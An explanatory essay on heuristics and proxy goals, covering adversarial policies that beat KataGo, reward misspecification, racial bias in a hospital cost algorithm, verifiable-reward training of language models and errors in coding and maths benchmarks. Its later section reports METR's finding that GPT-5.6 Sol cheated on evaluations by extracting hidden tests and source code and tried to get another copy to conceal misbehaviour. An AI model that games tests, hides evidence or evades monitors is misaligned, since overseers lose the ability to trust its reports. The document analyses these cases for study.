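Game-playing programs are the leading evidence that worst-case difficulty doesn't always matter in practice. David Lichtenstein and Michael Sipser proved in 1980 that Go on boards of any size is PSPACE-hard, and even the standard 19 × 19 board has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. Yet in 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. It used neural networks to suggest moves and estimate who was ahead, and searched only a tiny fraction of the possible continuations.

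In July 2026, the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo, the strongest open-source program, with a handicap of two stones, worth about 18 points. He lost the first and, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), won the other two, the last by 11.5 points. Some analysts had thought he might need as many as six stones. Three games are a small sample, and Shin said he couldn't be confident of winning consistently with two stones. In *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, Son quotes him as saying that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game".

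A Go program that loses to human amateurs can beat KataGo in an even game. Tony Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), trained the program solely to defeat KataGo, by letting it practise against a frozen copy whose evaluations it could query. It won 973 of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 "visits" (steps of its search) per move, and KataGo is already superhuman at 64.

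In the "cyclic attack", the attacker gets the Go program KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones. People can learn to carry out the attack, and even novices can learn to defend against it. A perfect player would never lose this way, so the fault lies in KataGo's approximation of perfect play, not in the goal of winning. The approximation is good in the positions that usually come up and very bad in some rare ones.

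In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs by training new attackers against each. KataGo's developer had made the first by starting some of the program's practice games from cyclic positions. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. For the third, they built a new program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network.

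| Repair | New attack | Attacker's wins | Defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions in training, version of December 2023 | Cyclic | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same | "Gift": the defender needlessly gives up two stones | 91% | 512 |
| Cyclic positions in training, version of May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker of the series | 42% | 65,536 |
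| The same | Newly trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic, adapted | 78% | 65,536 |

Retrained versions of KataGo almost always beat the attacks they had trained against, and the newly trained attacker in the table won only 4% of its games when the defender used 4,096 visits. But training that attacker took less than 5% of the computing used to train the defender.

An engineer who relies on a heuristic therefore has to ask whether anyone is choosing cases to make it fail. Tests on past weather are fairly good evidence of how well an airline's timetable will hold up, because the weather doesn't depend on the timetable. A bank's fraud detector faces people who try one trick after another until something works, much like the program that practised against KataGo. Its success rate on typical transactions is weak evidence of how it will do against them.

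Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might still make a Go program safe. The obstacle is the amount of computing needed to find the attacks, since the attacker's side of the nine rounds took 18 times as much as the defender's. They also suggest training methods that search for attacks automatically, and defences that keep changing while an attacker looks for a weakness.

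*ResTNet* (2024) reports a different repair, a network that combines the older design with a transformer. This hybrid significantly reduced the cyclic attack's success rate from an average of 70.44%. Tseng and colleagues describe it as more robust but still vulnerable.

*围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports on an August 2026 livestream in which the former champion Ke Jie said people could now beat top programs by deliberately playing senseless, messy moves, even after giving the program nine stones. His remark is much weaker evidence than a thousand recorded games, though it fits the earlier results. KataGo adopted transformer networks in the summer of 2026. *Transformers are here*, a notice from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that KataGo now plays significantly better and misreads complicated fights less often. But stronger play alone doesn't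 show that the cyclic weakness is gone. Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer also reached the level of top human players, and it still lost 78% of its games to the adapted attack.

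## Checking the computed answer against the decision that was meant

The rules of Go define a win exactly, but in most other applications someone has to replace the real goal with a proxy, something a computer can measure. A program can then solve the problem as written perfectly and still give a wrong answer to the real one.

Suppose the engineer rewards the can-collecting robot through a counter in its gripper, which adds 1 whenever the gripper closes on a can. The robot can drop a can and pick it up again three times in one step, using almost no charge. This earns a reward of 3 per step at either battery level, for a value of 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, while searching and recharging has a value of 16.95. Value iteration therefore returns a policy of standing still and repeatedly picking up the same can, which is optimal for this reward but doesn't collect any more cans.

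The questions in the section on rewards can catch some of these errors before training. Once there is a solution, the engineer can check it in four further ways:

1. Compare the solution with cases that people can judge. In an office with a single can, nobody could collect more than one, so a value of 30 must be wrong.
2. Look at how the robot gets its highest scores. An exploit often scores far better than honest work, so it tends to show up in the best runs and not in the typical ones.
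3. Change the proxy. The engineer could reward cans in the bin at the end of the day instead of pick-ups. If the best policy changes, somebody has to decide which measure is closer to what the manager wants.
4. Watch the results after release, using a measure that plays no part in the reward, such as the number of cans left on desks in the evening.

Taylor mentions two learning systems whose errors the second check would catch. One was a simulated bicycle that rode in circles because its designers rewarded it for moving towards its goal but did not penalise it for moving away. The other was a boat in a racing game that kept circling to collect the same rewards and never finished the course. In both cases the remedy was to rewrite the problem, because a better algorithm would only have found a more efficient way to circle.

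*Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) criticises a well-known paper by David Silver, Richard Sutton and colleagues, which argued that maximising reward is enough to produce most of the abilities we associate with intelligence. Their example was a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness, and so learns to recognise dirty dishes and to encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov replies that it could also maximise cleanliness by getting rid of the dishes, the pets and the family. He accepts that a designer could prevent this by adding constraints to the reward, so the example doesn't show that no reward would work. But somebody has to know which constraints are missing, and a more capable robot needs more of them. Somebody also has to check the constraints again whenever the household gains a pet or a child.

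### Patients who need extra care

A proxy used in practice can fail in ways that are harder to notice. Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use commercial software to help choose the patients who would benefit most. To make this computable, the systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and the software's developers then assume that these are the patients who will cost the most.

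Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used algorithm of this kind in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They could see its inputs, its scores and the quantity it was built to predict, which is unusual for outside researchers. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

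The algorithm uses a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict their total medical costs the following year. The hospital automatically identifies patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and refers those above the 55th to their doctors, who consider whether to enrol them.

The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost an average of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. The two results are compatible because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues list other reasons a sick person may receive less care, including transport, work, childcare,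 distrust of doctors and discrimination.

To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers simulated giving the places of healthier White patients above the threshold to sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Comparing only predicted costs with actual costs would not have revealed the fault. The researchers found it by comparing the scores with diagnoses and laboratory results, which the algorithm was not designed to predict. Among patients with the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes.

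Obermeyer and colleagues then changed the proxy. They trained three new algorithms in the same way on two-thirds of the data, each with a different target, and tested them on the rest. The table describes the roughly 3% of patients each algorithm scored highest.

| Target of the prediction | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
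|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The second to fourth columns differ by less than five percentage points from top to bottom, so each algorithm predicts all three quantities reasonably well. But the last column nearly doubles, so the choice of target matters more than a developer might conclude from the other three.

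The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the bias. Among patients with the same scores, it found that the Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than the White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggested keeping the data and training process but predicting a combination of health and cost. This change reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

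Part of this improvement was expected, because the new target included health and bias was also measured using health. The study shows which patients would be selected, but not whether the programme makes them healthier. The selection still relies on the assumption that the sickest patients benefit most, which could be false for someone so ill that extra appointments no longer help. The count of illnesses is also only a proxy for health, since people who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses.

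### Training on answers that a program can check

Developers of large language models have tried to avoid doubtful proxies by training them on tasks whose answers a program can check. This kind of training became a major stage of development in 2025.

For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the model writes, say, 16 solutions, and a program compares each final answer with the stored one, giving a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If four solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the four right solutions more likely, each with a weight of 0.75, and the twelve wrong ones less likely, each with a weight of 0.25. It repeats this over many problems. For programming tasks, the checker runs the model's code through a set of tests. Nobody has to write a worked solution or mark the reasoning.

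In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained in this way without first showing it human-written solutions. The share of problems the model solved at the first attempt on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%.

Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that some tasks, such as a sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. According to Wei's law, the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easily the task can be checked, and AI will eventually do every task that is both solvable and easy to check. The blog of LimX Dynamics, a robotics company, lists Wei's five conditions for easy checking: there is an objectively right answer, a check takes only seconds, many answers can be checked at once, the check's result closely reflects the answer's real quality, and the score ranks answers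 instead of only passing or failing them. People can sometimes create these conditions by preparing an answer key or tests in advance.

Willison (2025) quotes a similar claim by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who says that what matters is how far an AI system can "practice" a task. To practice, the system must be able to start again, make many attempts and receive a reward for them. Choosing a career does not meet the first condition, because a person cannot return to the starting point and choose again.

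Taken literally, Wei's law is too strong. Anyone can quickly check a proposed solution to a 3-SAT puzzle, but unless P = NP, no fast algorithm solves all such puzzles. The word "solvable" allows for this, but it also means we can't use the law to predict which tasks AI will learn. Training also needs occasional successes to reinforce. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, 16 attempts will almost certainly all score 0, and the training algorithm can't learn from them.

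In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues tested whether such training adds new abilities. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more when each had many. This suggests that training mainly made the models more likely to use methods they already had. The result may not hold for later models, which were trained for much longer.

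In *rethinking verifiability*, Kim distinguishes between cases where the user's own problem can be checked and cases where only related problems can be checked, because someone has stored their answers. A programmer who supplies tests with a request for code is an example of the first, and competition mathematics is an example of the second. A user who brings a new mathematics problem has no answer to compare with, and has to hope that what the model learned from the old problems carries over.

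Many tasks, such as explaining a diagnosis to a worried patient, have no single right answer. For these, developers can write a list of criteria, such as "mentions when to call an ambulance" or "avoids technical terms", and give each a weight. A second language model judges which criteria a response meets, and their total weight serves as the reward.

Anisha Gunjal and colleagues tried this in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which doctors wrote the criteria, their best version scored up to about 30% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained with a single overall mark for each response. The comparison favours their method somewhat, since HealthBench also scores responses against written criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), by another group, reported gains on writing and other open-ended tasks, but found that models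 learned to flatter the user or praise their own answers. As with Glukhov's kitchen robot, the designers discovered a missing constraint from the system's behaviour, and they had to add a criterion against it.

### Errors in the answer key

A check gives the right result only if the task and the stored answer are both correct. Recent audits of the tests used to compare language models have found many errors in both.

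SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair a fault in real software from a description of the fault. The model passes if its code passes hidden tests, some of which check the repair while others check that the rest of the software still works. Because many of the tasks were faulty, OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of them. In 2024 it published 500 tasks that seemed sound, each reviewed by three experts, as SWE-bench Verified.

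OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. This percentage doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose tasks that were hard for the model. But about 82 tasks were faulty, which is at least 16% of the 500, even though three experts had approved each one.

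In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too strict. One test required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. One description mentioned a single fault in a mathematical function, but the hidden tests came from a repair that fixed three faults.

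A model can pass such tests if it has seen the original repair during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning showed that it had memorized the needed setting from the software's release notes. All the models OpenAI tested, including some from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. A higher score on the faulty tasks may therefore mean that a model has memorized more of this material.

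OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and later in 2026 withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final judgement, and 200 were found to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and by their judgements 249 were broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall. Besides the two faults already described, some tasks had misleading descriptions, and some had tests so lax that incomplete repairs could pass.

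The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these passes presumably came from lax tests, and others from guessing or remembering what the tests required. The models have no doubt improved a lot, but the score can't show exactly how much.

In mathematics, a correct answer to a well-posed problem is correct for everyone. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research organisation Epoch AI. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and a computer compares the result with the stored answer. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3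 (v2)* (2026), the June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. The computer had compared the answers as instructed, but many of the problems or their stored answers were wrong.

Epoch AI and OpenAI both found errors in the tests by using the kind of AI system the tests were meant to measure. This is a practical way to find mistakes that people overlook, but it gives AI developers influence over how their own systems are scored. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems. It also audited both SWE-bench sets while its own models were being compared on them, though it published worked examples for SWE-bench Verified that others can check.

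These audits cover tests that many people have examined. Companies rarely publish the tasks they use for training, and those probably contain at least as many errors. An error also does more damage in training than in a test, because the algorithm reinforces whatever passes.

### Counting a broken rule as a success

A model can also pass a sound test without doing the task. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model over 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It then estimates the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

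METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a forbidden method. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its preliminary submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The result depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts:

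| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range that METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, even though the model and its attempts are the same in all three rows. METR doesn't consider any of the figures robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative. Counting them as failures may underestimate the model, because it might have been able to solve those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes measures something other than the ability to write software, although a company worried about break-ins might want to measure that too.

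METR adds that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so part of the problem may come from how people stated the rules. But the model's behaviour doesn't look like a simple misunderstanding, because OpenAI also reported incidents to METR in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

Penalising cheating whenever a monitor detects it makes the reward depend on not being caught, which is another proxy. A model that stops cheating and a model that cheats undetected would get the same reward. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train its models to make their written reasoning look acceptable, partly because such training could teach them to conceal their intentions. METR also finds it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was easy to see. If future models appeared to misbehave much less, METR would worry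 that they had learned to avoid detection, and it says that an evaluation before release can't determine whether they had.

METR's independence has limits. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says that this didn't change its conclusions.

### Decisions that computers could make but perhaps should not

All these remedies try to bring the written problem closer to the real one. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people should keep some decisions, such as court rulings and psychiatric judgements, even if a computer could make them. He conceded that a computer might get some of them right, but thought it would always do so on a basis that no person should accept, because it has not lived a human life.

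More accurate predictions can't answer this objection. It is most convincing for decisions that include working out what to aim for. Ji borrows the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between drifting into a new life and opting for it, which means facing the choice as one's own. Someone who follows a highly ranked career suggestion may drift into a life that turns out well. Ji thinks something has still gone wrong, because the person never had the chance to question the aims behind the ranking. This reason does not apply to the can-collecting robot, and it applies only weakly to a hospital sharing out a fixed number of places.

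*Assumptions of Making Things Computable* (Hildebrandt, 2021) begins with three claims: the things that matter are not computable, they can nevertheless be made computable, and there are different ways to do this, so the choice between them matters. The first two can both hold in the hospital's problem, because a person's need for care is not a number, but a developer can choose a number to represent it. The three targets that Obermeyer and colleagues compared are three ways of making that need computable, and they would give the places to different people.

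Hildebrandt considers the choice of proxy political and wants the people affected by it to take part. Patients had no say in the choice of proxy for the health-care algorithm. An industry review of the ten most widely used algorithms had judged them by how accurately they predicted cost, so developers were under little pressure to choose another target. But participation doesn't guarantee agreement, as the earlier example of the town and its hospital showed. Hildebrandt also gives the law the more limited role of restricting which goals and rewards a designer may use, without choosing the goal itself.

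Sometimes a decision should not be computed at all. In a 2020 article on making algorithms fairer, Kusner and Loftus warn against relying on an algorithm when ethnic origin influences almost every piece of information about a person, or when people have defeated earlier corrections by changing their behaviour. A better crime forecast, for example, would not resolve most objections to how the police treat a neighbourhood.

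But leaving a decision to people can also cause harm. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) studied New York City judges deciding whether to jail defendants before trial. It estimated that using an algorithm to rank defendants by risk could have reduced the number jailed by about 40% without increasing missed court dates. The estimate is uncertain because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Judges may also legitimately consider more than the risk of a missed date. Even so, a court that rejects such an algorithm on Weizenbaum's grounds may be jailing many people unnecessarily.

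In the health-care study, doctors had a say in which patients joined the programme, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random among those with similar scores, 18.3% would have been Black, so the doctors corrected very little of the bias. In a simulation, an algorithm that selected the same number of patients by predicted illness raised the share to 29.2%. The patients the algorithm chose had 7.6% of all active chronic illnesses in the sample, compared with 3.3% for those actually enrolled.

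The doctors were working from a biased score, and enrolment also depended on administrative rules, so this is not a clean comparison of people and machines. Still, it suggests that a person who approves each decision may have less influence than the one who chooses the algorithm's target. A hospital that wants its doctors' judgement to count should therefore ask them, and their patients, what the algorithm ought to predict.
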